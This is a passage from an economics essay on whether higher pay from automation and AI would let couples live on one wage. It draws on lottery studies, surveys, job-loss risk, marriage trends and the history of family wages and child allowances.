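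That shortfall is measured against the earlier trend, which had to slow eventually because, at two percentage points a year, every wife would have been in the labour force by about 2016. But that doesn't explain why the slowdown was sharpest among wives of rich men. Goldin offers another reason, that well-paid professional jobs increasingly demand long hours that are hard to combine with children. If she is right, some wives left their jobs because their families could not manage two such jobs, and their husbands' pay only made leaving possible. Either way, a rapid rise in rich men's pay slowed the growth of two-earner couples without reversing it.

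### What lottery winners do

A lottery prize makes a couple richer without changing what an hour of work pays, so any effect on how much they work comes from the extra money alone. A raise worth the same amount would reduce work by less, because the couple would also lose more pay for each hour they took off. Bezos's prediction is therefore more likely to hold for lottery winners than for couples who get a raise.

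*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, followed about 200,000 Swedish lottery players of working age. It compared only people who had the same chance of each prize, so luck alone decided who won more. A prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, lowered the winner's earnings by about 11,000 kronor a year, or 5.5% of the average. Earnings fell at once and stayed lower for more than ten years. Most of the drop came from winners working shorter hours rather than stopping work altogether.

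Married lottery winners cut their yearly earnings by 0.98 kronor for every 100 they won, and their spouses cut theirs by 0.52. If couples treated all their money as shared, it would not matter which partner had bought the ticket. The gap remained when Cesarini and colleagues looked only at couples in which both partners had entered the same draw. A wife may therefore cut her work less when her husband's pay rises than if she received the same money herself. Wages may differ from prizes, though, because couples are used to sharing them.

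American lottery winners cut their earnings more than Swedish winners do. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) used tax records to compare about 90,000 people who won at least $30,000 with people who won later. They spread each prize over the winner's remaining life to get a yearly value. For each extra dollar a year, households earned about 50 cents less, paid 10 cents less tax on their earnings and spent 60 cents more. The Swedish study's model implies that winners give up only 17 cents of after-tax pay per dollar at age 20, and 4 cents at age 60. Golosov and colleagues find that the difference between the countries remains when they use comparable measures.

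Suppose the couple earning 60 and 40 wins a prize worth 40 a year, enough to replace the pay from the second job. By the American estimate, they would cut their earnings by 20, half of that job's pay, and spend most of the rest of the prize. By the Swedish average of about 8 cents per dollar, they would cut their earnings by only about 3.

After a win, richer American households cut their earnings more than poorer ones did, but mostly stayed in work. For every $100 won, households in the top quarter of incomes earned $3.10 less a year, compared with $1.30 less in the bottom quarter. Winning $100,000 lowered the chance that the winner had a job by only 2 percentage points in the top quarter, compared with 5 in the bottom. Poorer winners were more likely to give up a job, perhaps because their jobs were less pleasant or offered less choice of hours.

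Unlike a lottery win, however, a productivity boom would make many families richer at once. A free Friday is worth more if your friends have one too, and employers might offer more three-day jobs if many workers wanted them. Work could then fall by more than the lottery studies suggest. But a boom would also raise rents, which one family's prize does not, and higher rents could make it harder for couples to give up a job.

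### Washing machines and chatbots

Technology also changes how much a family gains from having somebody at home. The economists Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu argued in 2005 that automating housework with electricity and appliances created two-earner couples by letting wives take paid jobs. In their model, housework takes either time or machines, so as machines get cheaper, a wife can take a job and the housework still gets done. They calculated that this could explain more than half of the rise in married women's employment over the twentieth century.

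The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan disputed the idea that appliances saved housewives much work. *Can AI Free Women from the Mental Load of Caregiving?* (Cooper, 2026) recounts her argument in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that washing machines and vacuum cleaners raised standards of cleanliness and gave housewives more to do. Valerie Ramey's later estimates partly support this. She estimated that women of prime working age spent only about six fewer hours a week on housework and childcare in 1965 than in 1900. Their weekly hours fell by another 12 by 2005, but men's rose by 13 over the whole century, and the average for the population rose slightly.

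The timing Ramey reports counts against the appliance theory. Most American homes had electricity, refrigerators and washing machines well before 1965, but the larger fall in women's housework came later, as women took jobs, and may have been a result of those jobs. A weaker version of the theory still fits this timing. A housewife with a washing machine could wash more often, while a wife with a job could use the same machine to keep up the old standard in less time. Appliances could therefore make paid work possible for many wives even if those who stayed at home were as busy as ever.

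Parents have treated childcare similarly. Carlson told Deseret News that mothers now spend more time caring for their children than mothers did in the 1960s and 1970s, when far fewer had jobs, and that fathers spend three times as much as fathers did then. Families have also bought more help. Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell (2026) report in *AI, household time, and productivity* that the share of American non-farm jobs in services families could provide for themselves, such as childcare, home healthcare and meals, grew from about 11% in 1990 to 15.7% in 2025.

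AI has so far helped more with paperwork and homework than with housework. Google researchers sorted millions of conversations with its Gemini model into the categories of the American Time Use Survey. Coyle (2026), who advised the project, reports in *Unpaid Work in the AI Age* that education's share of the conversations was 5.8 times its share of people's time. For government services and civic duties, the ratio was nearly 20. Cooking and cleaning made up a smaller share of the conversations than of people's time.

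The high ratio of 20 reflects how little time people spend on these tasks. Coyle cites an estimate that Americans spend six working days a year dealing with government bureaucracy. If AI did all of it, each person would save less than an hour a week, too little to change whether a family needs somebody at home. A robot that could cook, clean and do the laundry would matter far more, and if the appliance theory is right, it would make it easier for couples to keep two jobs.

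AI could also make time at home more valuable. In Coyle's example, a British lawyer might charge £12,000 to settle a dead parent's estate, but a chatbot can increasingly do much of the paperwork for free. A parent with an AI tutor might likewise replace paid lessons. If such savings became large, a partner at home could contribute more to the family budget without earning anything. But people with jobs can use a chatbot in the evening too, so this gives single-earner couples only a modest advantage.

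### What parents say they want

In the Pew survey of March 2026, Minkin and colleagues found that 60% of parents who work full-time think they spend too little time with their children, mostly because of work. 52% said their job made it harder to be a good parent. The researchers did not ask whether parents would give up their job, or which arrangement they would choose if money were not a concern.

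Couples in which the mother works part-time seem to get some benefit for both their finances and their children. Of the parents in such couples, 62% said their arrangement was good for the family's finances and 59% said it was good for their children. Parents in couples with two full-time jobs were more likely to say their arrangement was good for finances and less likely to say it was good for their children, while the reverse was true of one-earner couples. These parents were judging their own arrangements, and people tend to approve of their own choices.

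The preferences people report about work depend on the options a survey gives them. In 2019, Gallup asked Americans whether they would rather have a job outside the home or look after the house and family if they were free to do either. Among women, 56% chose the job and 39% chose home, while mothers of children under 18 split almost evenly. When Pew offered part-time work as a third option in 2012, 47% of mothers called it ideal, 32% preferred a full-time job and 20% wanted no job.

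A mother who wants to work three days a week has to choose between a job and home when she answers Gallup's question. Gallup's figures suggest that many more mothers want to be at home than are. According to Pew's figures, the share of mothers who want no job is close to the share of couples in which only the father works, and the unmet demand is for part-time jobs. Both surveys are several years old and include single mothers, so neither shows how many couples today would choose to have one earner. But the difference between their results is a good reason to distrust any survey that doesn't offer shorter hours as an answer.

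Preferences can also follow behaviour. In 1970, most American wives endorsed the traditional division of roles, although many had jobs. By 1980, Ruggles reports, most wives approved of married women working. He describes a feedback loop in which people adjust their attitudes to the way they live, and the new attitudes encourage further change. A study of families in Detroit found that people became more accepting of divorce after divorcing. If more couples lived on one wage, more might come to prefer it. Today's answers therefore don't rule out a return to single-earner couples, but they aren't evidence that one is coming.

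The partner who stays home may also lose influence. Ruggles argues that the balance of power within marriages shifted as wives began to earn. In 1958, a bank guard complained to the *New York Mirror* that working wives "begin feeling they have more to say than the father". Many wives presumably saw that as an advantage. In the Swedish lottery results, the partner who won gave up more work than the other, which suggests that it still matters who brings in the money. A raise for one partner therefore doesn't replace the say in how the family lives that the other gains by earning, or the insurance that a second income provides if the first job disappears.

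### Couples who want one earner and couples who want two

Some two-earner couples can't afford the life they want, while others already have it. Both look the same in employment figures, but a productivity boom would affect them differently.

Some couples would live on one income if it covered an ordinary home and their children's needs. Bezos's argument is sound for them, because higher pay for one partner, or lower prices for those things, would let the other stop work. The American lottery results suggest that such couples are more common among poorer households, where a given sum leads more people to leave their jobs. These households are also the least likely to get a large raise from automation if it favours owners and highly skilled workers.

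Other couples want two careers, or would rather buy more than work less. A general rise in pay gives them no reason to give up a job, and it may make the second one more attractive. Between 1969 and 1989, wives of well-paid men entered work fastest, although their families needed the money least. Couples who choose two jobs for these reasons are not evidence that one wage has become too low.

Many parents seem to want both partners to work, but for fewer hours in total. Swedish lottery winners mostly made this choice, and so did the largest group of mothers in Pew's 2012 survey. It resembles Bezos's three-day week more than his single-earner family. In the United States, though, working fewer hours often means losing benefits as well as pay. Only 37% of part-time working parents can get health insurance through their job, compared with 87% of those working full-time, according to Minkin and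 colleagues. A couple that could live comfortably on one and a half paychecks may keep two full-time jobs, or have one partner stop work altogether, because employers offer too few good part-time jobs.

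## What a one-earner family risks when jobs are uncertain

A couple that gives up its second paycheck because the first has become large enough to support the family also gives up its insurance against losing the first. The coverage ratio doesn't measure this risk, because it compares a year's pay with a year's costs as if the job were certain to last.

### Two couples with the same income

Suppose two couples each have an income of 100. One has a single earner, and in the other each partner earns 50. Every job has a 5% chance of disappearing in a given year. Let p be that chance, and let q be the chance that one partner loses a job in a year when the other does. For the couple with two earners:

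chance of losing everything = p × q

chance of losing half = 2 × p × (1 − q)

If the two risks are independent, q is also 5%. If the same technology can do both partners' work, q is higher, and the table uses 40% as an illustration. The last column assumes that anyone who loses a job has a new one by the next year.

| Couple | Loses everything | Loses half | Loses nothing | At least one total loss in ten years |
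|---|---|---|---|---|
| One earner | 5% | 0% | 95% | 40% |
| Two earners, independent risks | 0.25% | 9.5% | 90.25% | 2% |
| Two earners, same technology | 2% | 6% | 92% | 18% |

Each of the three couples loses an average of 5% of its income a year. If a couple can get by on 50, two jobs are far safer than one, even when both partners do similar work. But if rent and other bills come to 80, losing either job is a crisis. The couple with two independent jobs then has a crisis in almost 10% of years, about twice as often as the couple with one job.

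In 2003, Warren and Tyagi argued that families are vulnerable when they commit both incomes to fixed costs. After a job loss, Tyagi told The Christian Science Monitor in *Two incomes, more debt?*, "there's no way to cut back on the mortgage". Warren advised couples to ask whether they could survive without one of their incomes.

A second job is better insurance after a productivity boom than before it, provided that the couple doesn't spend the raise. Suppose partners earning 60 and 40 each get a 67% raise, so that they earn 100 and 67 and the larger paycheck equals their old combined income. They keep both jobs and go on spending 100. If they lose the smaller paycheck, they can still cover their spending but can no longer save. If they lose the larger one, the other covers two-thirds of their spending.

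Nobody knows how closely AI will link the risks to two partners' jobs. *Job Displacement, Family Dynamics and Spousal Labor Supply* (Halla, Schmieder and Weber, 2020) found that only 8% of two-earner couples in Austria worked in the same narrowly defined industry. Working in different industries protects a couple if a single industry collapses, but it protects them less against AI, because the same software could do much of the work of a hospital's bookkeeper and a bank's claims clerk.

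### Reserve earners

Warren and Tyagi also argued that the old one-earner family had its own form of insurance. As Harvard Law School's *Stuck in the middle* summarises their claim, if the working parent lost a job, the parent at home would often go to work and replace some of the lost income. A two-earner couple lacks this backup because both partners already work.

The logic is sound. If the partner at home could always find a job that paid 50, the one-earner couple in the table would never lose all its income and would lose half in only 5% of years, making it safer than the two-earner couple. The argument depends on how often partners actually find work and how much they earn.

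In Austria, few wives took a job when their husbands lost theirs. Halla and colleagues followed about 48,000 couples in which the husband lost his job between 1990 and 2007 because his employer closed or laid off many workers at once. Over the next five years, the husbands earned 24% less than similar men whose employers had no such layoffs. The wives' employment rate rose by one percentage point and their earnings rose by about 2%. Only half of the wives had a job beforehand, so many could have started work. But the estimates imply that among wives who had been at home, only about two more in every hundred were in work. A rough calculation from the paper's figures suggests that wives replaced less than 3% of what their husbands had lost.

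Unemployment benefits did more at first, but most people's ran out after 20 to 39 weeks, and then they could get only a smaller, means-tested payment. The wives do seem to have tried to find work, since the share registered as looking rose by about a sixth. Mothers whose youngest child was between 3 and 15 responded most, while mothers of younger children, who had little access to nurseries, did not respond. Wives who had earned well before marriage were about twice as likely to take a job as those who had not. Halla and colleagues found no significant response in districts where male unemployment was high.

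Austrians hold unusually traditional views about mothers' work, so the American evidence matters too. *Worker Displacement and the Added Worker Effect* (Stephens, 2001) used a long-running survey of American families and found that wives worked more after their husbands lost a job, and that the increase lasted. *For Better or For Worse* (Mai, 2026) found a smaller response in more recent data. It linked payroll and census records for about 109,000 workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 2007 and 2017. Five years later, these workers still earned over $1,000 less per quarter than comparable workers. Their partners were barely more likely to have a job, and on average earned slightly less than before.

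That average is a poor test of Warren and Tyagi's claim, because 69% of the laid-off men's wives already had jobs. It also combines couples who reacted in opposite ways. Partners under 50 with children took on more work, as the reserve-earner theory predicts. Young wives without children often worked less, especially those in the same industry as their husbands, perhaps because the couple moved for his new job. In older couples, both partners tended to leave work. Mai interprets this as joint retirement, so such a couple could lose both incomes after a layoff.

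A parent at home is therefore some protection for a family with school-age children, but a weak one. It would probably be weakest if AI put many people out of work at once, because their partners would all be looking for jobs in the same bad market.

### What the partner at home gives up

The calculation so far assumes that the couple stays together and shares its money. If they don't, the partner without pay carries more of the risk. After a divorce, the earner still has a job and a work history, while the other partner may have neither. Halla and colleagues found that a husband's layoff slightly raised the chance of divorce, so a family can face both at once. If the earner dies, a one-earner couple's whole income ends unless there is insurance or a survivor's pension, whereas a two-earner couple loses only part of its income when one partner dies.

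Time out of work also lowers later pay. If each year of experience adds 2% to a worker's wage, someone who leaves a job paying 40 and returns after ten years earns 40 instead of 49. The couple may find this worthwhile as long as they share a budget, but after a divorce the whole loss falls on the person who stayed home. Divorce can also reduce that person's pension. American Social Security pays a spouse with little work history up to half of the earner's pension, but a divorced spouse can claim it only if the marriage lasted at least ten years.

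Some partners without paid work stay in marriages they would rather leave. Ruggles reports that between 1880 and 1990, divorce and separation were more common in the times and places where American women could find jobs. Divorce rates among one-earner couples may therefore be low partly because leaving is expensive.

Even in a lasting marriage, a sufficient wage does not guarantee that everyone in the home has enough. If a family's C is 1.1 but the earner spends a fifth of his take-home pay on things outside the basket, the rest covers only 88% of what the family needs. In *Crust or crumb?*, Horrell and Oxley (1999) used household budgets from 1889 and 1890 to study how British industrial families that depended on a man's wage divided what they had. Many were poor enough to face harsh choices about who got what. Each person's options outside the home and relative worth seem to have affected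 how families shared, though parents did not simply favour the children with better local job prospects. A partner with no earnings and little prospect of any would be in a weak position in such a household. Wives today have far more legal protection, and a family with a comfortable wage has fewer harsh choices to make.

### Are men's or women's jobs more exposed to AI?

Whether men's or women's jobs are more exposed to automation depends on whether software or machines do the work. The ILO estimated in 2025 that 9.6% of women's jobs in high-income countries, and 3.5% of men's, are in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Women do most clerical work, which accounts for much of the gap. These figures are not forecasts of layoffs. Industrial robots have mostly done work that men used to do, and self-driving vehicles would too. In 2015 Ruggles put the number of American driving jobs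 at about 7 million.

If a husband is an electrician and his wife is an office administrator, she is more likely to lose her job than he is if office software advances faster than robots. That might leave the couple with one earner, though not in the way Bezos means. It would also make a spouse at home less useful as a reserve earner, because office work is one of the easier kinds of job to return to after years away. If robots and vehicles catch up, his job becomes the riskier one. Couples can't know which will happen first, so they have a reason to value having two different kinds of job.

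### Men's pay and the decline of marriage

A couple also has to form before it can live on one income. In 1960, 75% of American-born men aged 25 to 29 lived with a wife, and by 2013 only 24% did. Ruggles estimates that young men's falling relative income accounts for 41% of that decline, and that occupation, employment and education account for another 13%. To estimate the effect of relative income, he divides each man's income by the median for men of the same age 30 years earlier, roughly his father's generation. He sorts the men from both years into ten groups by that ratio and calculates how far marriage would have fallen if only the sizes of the groups had changed. The top group, where marriage was most common, included 28% of young men in 1960 and 1% in 2013.

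Winship (2022), in *Bringing Home the Bacon*, instead uses a fixed threshold of about $33,700 in 2021 dollars, after tax and including benefits. In 1979, three-quarters of young married fathers who were their family's only earner made more than that. Among all men aged 25 to 29, 35% earned that much in 1962, 63% in 1969 and 58% in 2019. The share who reached a higher threshold, the median pay of those same fathers, was the highest on record in 2019. Yet the share of young men who were married and living with children fell from 62% in 1963 to 12% in 2021.

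Both can be right about the numbers, because relative income can fall sharply while pay stays the same. Suppose young men earn 10 in one generation, 40 in the next and 40 in the one after. Their income relative to the previous generation's falls from 4 to 1, although their pay hasn't dropped. Something like this happened in the United States, where young men in 1961 earned four times what men their age had earned 30 years earlier, at the start of the Great Depression. Later generations could not easily repeat that gain.

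Some of the disagreement comes from smaller choices. Ruggles's data end in 2013, when young men's pay had not recovered from the recession of 2008, while Winship's main comparison runs to 2019. Winship also counts employer benefits, subtracts taxes and leaves out men who worked only part of the year because they were studying. In his data, young men's median earnings before tax still fell by 9% between 1969 and 2019, but the median after tax and with benefits did not change.

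Winship's fixed threshold is the better test of whether a young man can support a family as his grandfather did, and it gives little support to the idea that most men lost that ability. It doesn't refute Ruggles, who argues that people wait to marry until they can live as well as they expected to when growing up. But the 41% is weaker evidence of cause than it looks, because marriage also fell from 88% to 43% among men in the top group for relative income. Marriage may also raise men's pay, perhaps by as much as 25% according to research that Winship cites. If so, the decline in marriage could be partly a cause of young men's lower incomes as well as a result of them.

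Women's pay changed far more than men's. In 1962, 1% of women aged 25 to 29 earned more than Winship's lower threshold, compared with half in 2019. A woman who can support herself has less need to marry a man she has doubts about, even if he earns as much as men did two generations ago.

### Lost factory jobs, robots and marriage

National trends can't separate men's pay from everything else that changed after 1960. Studies that compare places do better. In *When Work Disappears*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2019) use the growth of Chinese imports between 1990 and 2014, which hit some American towns much harder than others. They distinguish imports that competed with industries employing mostly men from those that competed with industries employing mostly women. The table shows the effect of a one-point rise in import competition, about what an average area experienced in a decade:

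| Outcome | Imports hit men's jobs | Imports hit women's jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18–39 who are married | −3.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Births per 1,000 women aged 20–39 | −4.7 | +2.0 |
| Mothers who are unmarried | +3.3 points | −2.6 points |
| Children in poverty | +2.1 points | −1.1 points (not significant) |

The two columns have opposite signs, which suggests that marriage depends on what men can earn compared with women. If a weak economy simply discouraged marriage, the signs would match. But men in the affected towns also became poorer in absolute terms, and Autor and colleagues say they can't cleanly separate the two explanations. Trade also explains only a modest part of the decline in marriage. An average decade's imports, affecting both kinds of job, lowered the share of young women who were married by about one percentage point, while the actual share fell by seven points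 a decade.

Robots had a similar but less clear effect. *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility* (Anelli, Giuntella and Stella, 2021) compares American local labour markets from 2005 to 2016, using the same approach as Acemoglu and Restrepo's robot study. Where exposure rose by 1.9 robots per thousand workers, men's income fell by 5.8% and women's by a statistically insignificant 1.6%. The share of people divorced rose by 9%, from a base of about 10%, and the share living with an unmarried partner rose by 10%. The share married fell by only 1%, which could be chance. Births to married women fell by 12% and births to unmarried women rose by 15%, leaving total births unchanged.

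In these years, employment rose for both men and women in the places with more robots, so the likely cause is lower-paid work rather than a lack of work. AI could likewise unsettle families without causing mass unemployment.

Higher pay for men may no longer lead to more marriages. Anelli and colleagues describe two American energy booms that raised the pay of less-educated men. The Appalachian coal boom of the 1970s led to more marriages. The fracking boom of the 2000s led to more births but had no effect on marriage, perhaps because having children outside marriage had become more acceptable. A boom that also raised women's pay would give couples even less financial reason to marry.

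### Lone parents in a one-wage economy

Many parents would therefore have no partner who could stay at home. According to Winship, the share of American mothers aged 25 to 29 who were single rose from 6% in 1963 to 40% in 2021. In Hawaii County, a lone parent with two children needs 21% more pay than the sole earner in a couple with two children, mostly to cover childcare. General pay growth could make childcare more expensive too.

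Winship finds that benefits have greatly helped single mothers' families. In 1979, 19% of less-educated single mothers in their late twenties had a family income, including tax credits and most benefits, above the typical pay of less-educated men of the same age. In 2019, 56% did. He thinks this support has made marriage less necessary. But the mother's income has to feed her children as well, while the man's may support only him, so she may have more than he earns and still be unable to cover her family's basket.

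Lone parents have the same 5% chance as a one-earner couple of losing all their earnings, but no partner who could look for work. They would gain if many couples gave up one of their two jobs, because they would then compete for homes against families with one wage instead of two. If couples could afford to give up a job but kept both, lone parents would still bid against couples with two paychecks, each larger than before.

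## Paying for dependants through wage rules, allowances and taxes

Employers pay for work, so a father of four usually earns the same as a childless colleague in the same job. Since the nineteenth century, unions and governments have tried to make up for this, either by raising men's wages enough to support a family or by paying parents for each child. Productivity limited what a country could afford, but these choices helped determine which families could live on one wage.

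### The unions' demand for a family wage

In 1877 Henry Broadhurst, secretary of Britain's Trades Union Congress, told its members that wives belonged at home and should not have to compete with men for a living. In the 1880s the congress also voted for equal pay. The two positions are compatible, because an employer who has to pay women as much as men can't save money by replacing men with women.

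According to Creighton's *The Rise of the Male Breadwinner Family* (1996), the family wage and the male-breadwinner family spread through the British working class from the mid-nineteenth century. Historians disagree about why. Janssens reviews the main explanations in *The Rise and Decline of the Male Breadwinner Family?* Economists usually stress rising pay, which let more men support a wife at home. Wally Seccombe stresses industry's growing need for healthier and more skilled workers than overstretched families could supply. Heidi Hartmann and Sylvia Walby argue that working men pushed women out of good jobs to protect their authority at home. Jane Humphries replied that wives gained too, because less competition for jobs raised wages and the family got unpaid care. But Hal Benenson found that between 1890 and 1914, well-organised women in the Lancashire cotton mills resisted men's attempts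 to keep wives out.

The contrast between mining and mill families suggests that the availability of local jobs for women mattered, along with men's pay and interests. Unions could ask for a family wage without trying to exclude anyone from work. Janssens cites Michael Hanagan's finding that workers around Saint-Étienne in France used the demand to resist pay cuts but rarely called for employers to dismiss women.

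### Australia's Harvester judgment

In Australia a judge ordered a family wage, whereas in Britain unions bargained for one. In 1907 H.V. McKay, who made harvesting machines near Melbourne, applied for exemption from a new tax of £6 on each machine. Manufacturers were exempt if they paid "fair and reasonable" wages, and an import duty of £12 protected them from foreign competition. Farmers were therefore likely to pay part of the cost of better wages through higher harvester prices.

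Justice Henry Higgins decided that a fair wage had to meet the normal needs of a worker "living in a civilized community", which included supporting a wife and three children. McKay paid his labourers 6 shillings a day, and Higgins set the standard at 7, or 42 shillings for a 48-hour week. The average unskilled man probably earned about 33 shillings a week. According to the Fair Work Commission's *Waltzing Matilda and the Sunshine Harvester Factory*, a history by Australia's present wage tribunal, Higgins had 11 household budgets as evidence, none from a labourer. Those families had between one and seven children, with an average of just over three. In 1921 another judge said that an average of 1.6 was a better estimate for the country.

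The High Court soon struck down the tax law, but Higgins's court kept using the 7 shillings in its rulings, and state tribunals had adopted it by the 1920s. By one estimate, legally binding wage awards covered 7% of the workforce in 1913 and 59% in 1929. Only about 5% of married women were in the formal workforce in 1911, so most Australian families already relied on a man's wage before the rule covered them. The judgment increased what many of those families could buy.

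It also left open what to pay women. In 1912 Higgins ruled that men and women who picked fruit should both get a shilling an hour, because employers would otherwise replace men with lower-paid women. Only women packed the fruit, and he set their rate at ninepence. He reasoned that the law obliged men, but not women, to support a family. In 1919 he set women's basic wage at 35 shillings a week, 54% of the men's 65 shillings.

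A bachelor therefore received enough to support a wife and three children, while a widow with three children usually received enough for one person. The 1911 census counted more than 109,000 women in industry as breadwinners. The rule also gave wives less reason to take a job, because a second full-time wage at these rates raised a couple's income by 54% instead of 100%.

Women's basic rate rose to 75% of men's during the Second World War. The Fair Work Commission explains that a 1969 ruling granted equal pay only for equal work alongside men and excluded jobs done mostly by women. A 1972 ruling extended equal pay to work of equal value, and in 1974 the tribunal formally gave up the family wage. The historian Charles Fahey, quoted in Museums Victoria's *The World's First Minimum Wage*, thinks the Harvester judgment made equal pay harder to win. That seems right, because a wage meant to cover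 a wife gave employers and judges a respectable reason to pay women less.

### Ford's five dollars and the bars on married women

Henry Ford introduced a family wage without a court ordering him to. In January 1914 his company raised the pay of qualifying workers from about $2.34 for a nine-hour day to $5 for eight hours. The assembly line had made the factory far more productive, but men hated the work, and in 1913 Ford had to hire about 50,000 people to keep a workforce of about 14,000. Turnover fell sharply after the raise, so the raise partly paid for itself.

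About half of the $5 was officially a share of profits, and Ford attached conditions to it. Inspectors visited workers at home to check that they were sober, thrifty and clean. A married man had to live with his family and support it, and he could lose the profit share if his wife went out to work. Women did not qualify at first. Productivity made the raise affordable, but the company decided which families got it. Not every employer could have copied Ford's success, because some of the benefit came from paying more than other employers did.

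Many employers refused to employ wives. In 1942, according to Claudia Goldin, 87% of American school districts would not hire a married woman as a teacher, and 70% would not keep a single woman who married. The British civil service dropped its marriage bar in 1946, the Australian public service in 1966 and the Irish civil service in 1973. These bars created single-earner couples without ensuring that the husband earned enough to support a family. Men may have earned slightly more because they had fewer competitors, but the wartime evidence from American states suggests that this gain was much smaller than the wage a wife lost.

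### Eleanor Rathbone's phantom children

Eleanor Rathbone, a British campaigner who later became a member of Parliament, attacked the uniform family wage in *The Disinherited Family* (1924), arguing that it gave most men too much and some far too little. According to her figures, reported in a Spectator review (1924), about half of the men on a full wage had no dependent children, 30% had one or two, fewer than 10% had three and 10% had more. If every man were paid enough for a family of five, employers would be paying for three million nonexistent wives and 16 million nonexistent children, while 1.25 million real children would still not be provided for.

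Among ten men who roughly match her figures, five have no children to support, three have five between them, one has three and one has five. If each man's wage covers three children, the ten wages pay for 30 children. The men have only 13, and two children in the family of five are still not covered.

Britain was also not productive enough to pay every worker such a wage, however strong the unions were. In *The Meaning of Family Endowment*, Stocks (1921) estimated that paying every adult worker, male or female, enough to support five or six children would cost about £4.5 billion a year, probably more than Britain's whole national income. Citing Arthur Bowley's figures, she wrote that in 1911 the country could only just have paid men 35 shillings a week and women 20, even if it had abolished all income from property and cut every salary to £160 a year.

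Rathbone wanted to pay for actual children instead. Albert Piddington, who chaired an Australian inquiry, had already proposed a way to do this. He found in 1920 that a couple with three children needed £5 16s a week. According to *Notes for the Study of Family Allowances*, a pamphlet from about 1924, the government objected that paying every man this much would cost more than the country produced. The wage would also have provided for three million children when there were only 900,000. Piddington then proposed a weekly wage of £4 for every worker, plus 12 shillings for each child. Employers would fund the child payments through a common pool, contributing the same amount for every worker, so that none had a reason to hire only bachelors.

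The contribution was £27 18s a year, or about 10s 9d a week, so each worker would have cost £4 10s 9d a week. That was 22% less than the £5 16s and almost exactly Melbourne's basic wage at the time, £4 11s. Employers there could have covered every worker's children without spending more on labour, but only if workers without children accepted 11 shillings a week less. A family with six children would have received twice as much for them as a family with three.

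That explains why many unions were suspicious. In France, employers' pools covered about two million workers by 1923, roughly half of those in industry. The secretary of the main French union federation supported the allowances but admitted they had affected bachelors' wages. British unions also feared losing one of their best arguments for higher pay. Even so, by 1942 some 200 members of Parliament backed a motion for allowances, according to Hansard (1942), and the Treasury put the gross cost at £132 million a year.

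In *Children's Allowances*, part of the 1942 report that shaped Britain's welfare state, Beveridge argued, as Rathbone had, that wages can't guarantee a minimum to families of every size because they depend on what a man produces and not on the size of his family. From 1946 Britain paid 5 shillings a week for each child after the first. The government had planned to pay fathers, but Rathbone and her allies got the money paid to mothers.

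### What today's taxes and benefits do to a one-earner couple

A child benefit that doesn't depend on income pays a family the same amount whether one partner has a job or both do, so it helps a one-earner couple afford its basket without reducing the financial gain from a second job. In 2021 the United States temporarily raised its child tax credit to $3,000 or $3,600 per child and paid it even to parents without earnings. Child poverty, by the supplemental measure, fell from 9.7% in 2020 to 5.2% in 2021, then rose to 12.4% in 2022 after the increase had ended. Pandemic payments to adults account for part of the swing. Most early studies found no clear drop in parents' employment, but the monthly payments lasted only half a year, which was too short for many couples to reorganise their lives.

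Limits on benefits can bring Rathbone's problem back. From 2017 until April 2026, Britain paid most families on means-tested benefits nothing extra for a third or later child, so a couple with four children and one low wage usually received means-tested support for only two of them.

The Institute for Family Studies' *Can Your Family Survive on One Income?* proposes raising the American child tax credit from $2,200 to $4,500. The institute, which promotes marriage, reports that two-earner couples' incomes were 17% higher than one-earner couples' in 1960 and 42% higher in 2024. The larger credit would add $4,600 a year for the median man with two children. If he could receive all of it in cash, his coverage ratio would rise from 0.97 to about 1.03 in Montgomery County, but only from 0.79 to 0.84 in Essex County. Two-earner couples would get the same $4,600, so the dollar gap between them and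 one-earner couples would not change.

Joint taxation does favour one-earner couples. The United States taxes most married couples on their combined income, with tax bands about twice as wide as a single person's. The table applies the 2026 federal income tax to partners who can earn $60,000 and $40,000, before any child credit:

| | Taxed jointly | Taxed separately |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first partner works | $2,840 | $5,020 |
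| Both partners work | $7,640 | $7,640 |
| Extra tax if the second partner takes a job | $4,800 | $2,620 |

Joint taxation saves the one-earner couple $2,180, because the earner can use the other partner's unused tax-free allowance and low tax band. If the second partner takes the $40,000 job, the couple loses the whole saving. Joint taxation therefore makes it easier to live on one wage but reduces the gain from earning a second. Britain taxes partners separately, so one earner on £60,000 pays about £4,900 more in income tax and National Insurance than two earners on £30,000 each pay together.

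Couples respond to these incentives. The economist Sara LaLumia estimates that wives' employment fell by about two percentage points after the United States introduced joint taxation in 1948. Sweden moved to separate taxation in 1971, and Håkan Selin estimates that wives' employment in 1975 would have been ten percentage points lower under the old rules. Swedish tax rates were much higher than American ones, so wives gained more from the change. Couples also defend such rules when they benefit from them. Janssens reports that in 1958 West German husbands protested so strongly against losing their tax advantage as breadwinners that the government dropped the reform.

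Subsidies for paid childcare have the opposite effect. In England, working parents of children from nine months old can get 30 hours of free care a week in term time, but both partners in a couple normally need a job. A couple with one partner at home gets less or nothing, although its taxes help fund the scheme. After Quebec introduced cheap childcare in 1997, employment among mothers with partners rose by about eight percentage points relative to the rest of Canada. The Institute for Family Studies wants to open the American childcare credit to single-earner families for costs such as preschool and summer camp. That would treat single-earner and dual-earner families more equally, but some of the money would go to families who need less care.

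Finland pays parents of children under three who don't use a public nursery. This is the most direct support for a partner at home, and it has the clearest drawbacks. Jonathan Gruber, Kristiina Huttunen and Tuomas Kosonen found that higher payments reduced mothers' employment even in the long run and slightly worsened children's early test results. Families that would have kept a parent at home anyway are better off, but the payment also leads some mothers to stay away from work long enough to damage their later careers.

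### If income moves from wages to capital

All these policies assume that someone in the family earns a good enough wage to supplement. If automation moves income from workers to owners, governments could tax the owners and share out the money, give everyone a stake in the owners' assets, or top up wages.

In the earlier example, output per hour doubles to $120 while labour's share falls from 60% to 50%. Typical pay then reaches $42 an hour, but a couple needs $48 to replace its second income, a shortfall of $12,000 over a 2,000-hour year. The fall in labour's share moves $12 an hour from workers to owners. Suppose the government collects half of that, and 60% of adults have jobs. It could pay every adult $7,200 a year, or add $6 to every hour's wage:

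| Use of the money | Couple with no job | One full-time job | Two full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payment to every adult | $14,400 | $14,400 | $14,400 |
| Wage subsidy of $6 an hour | $0 | $12,000 | $24,000 |

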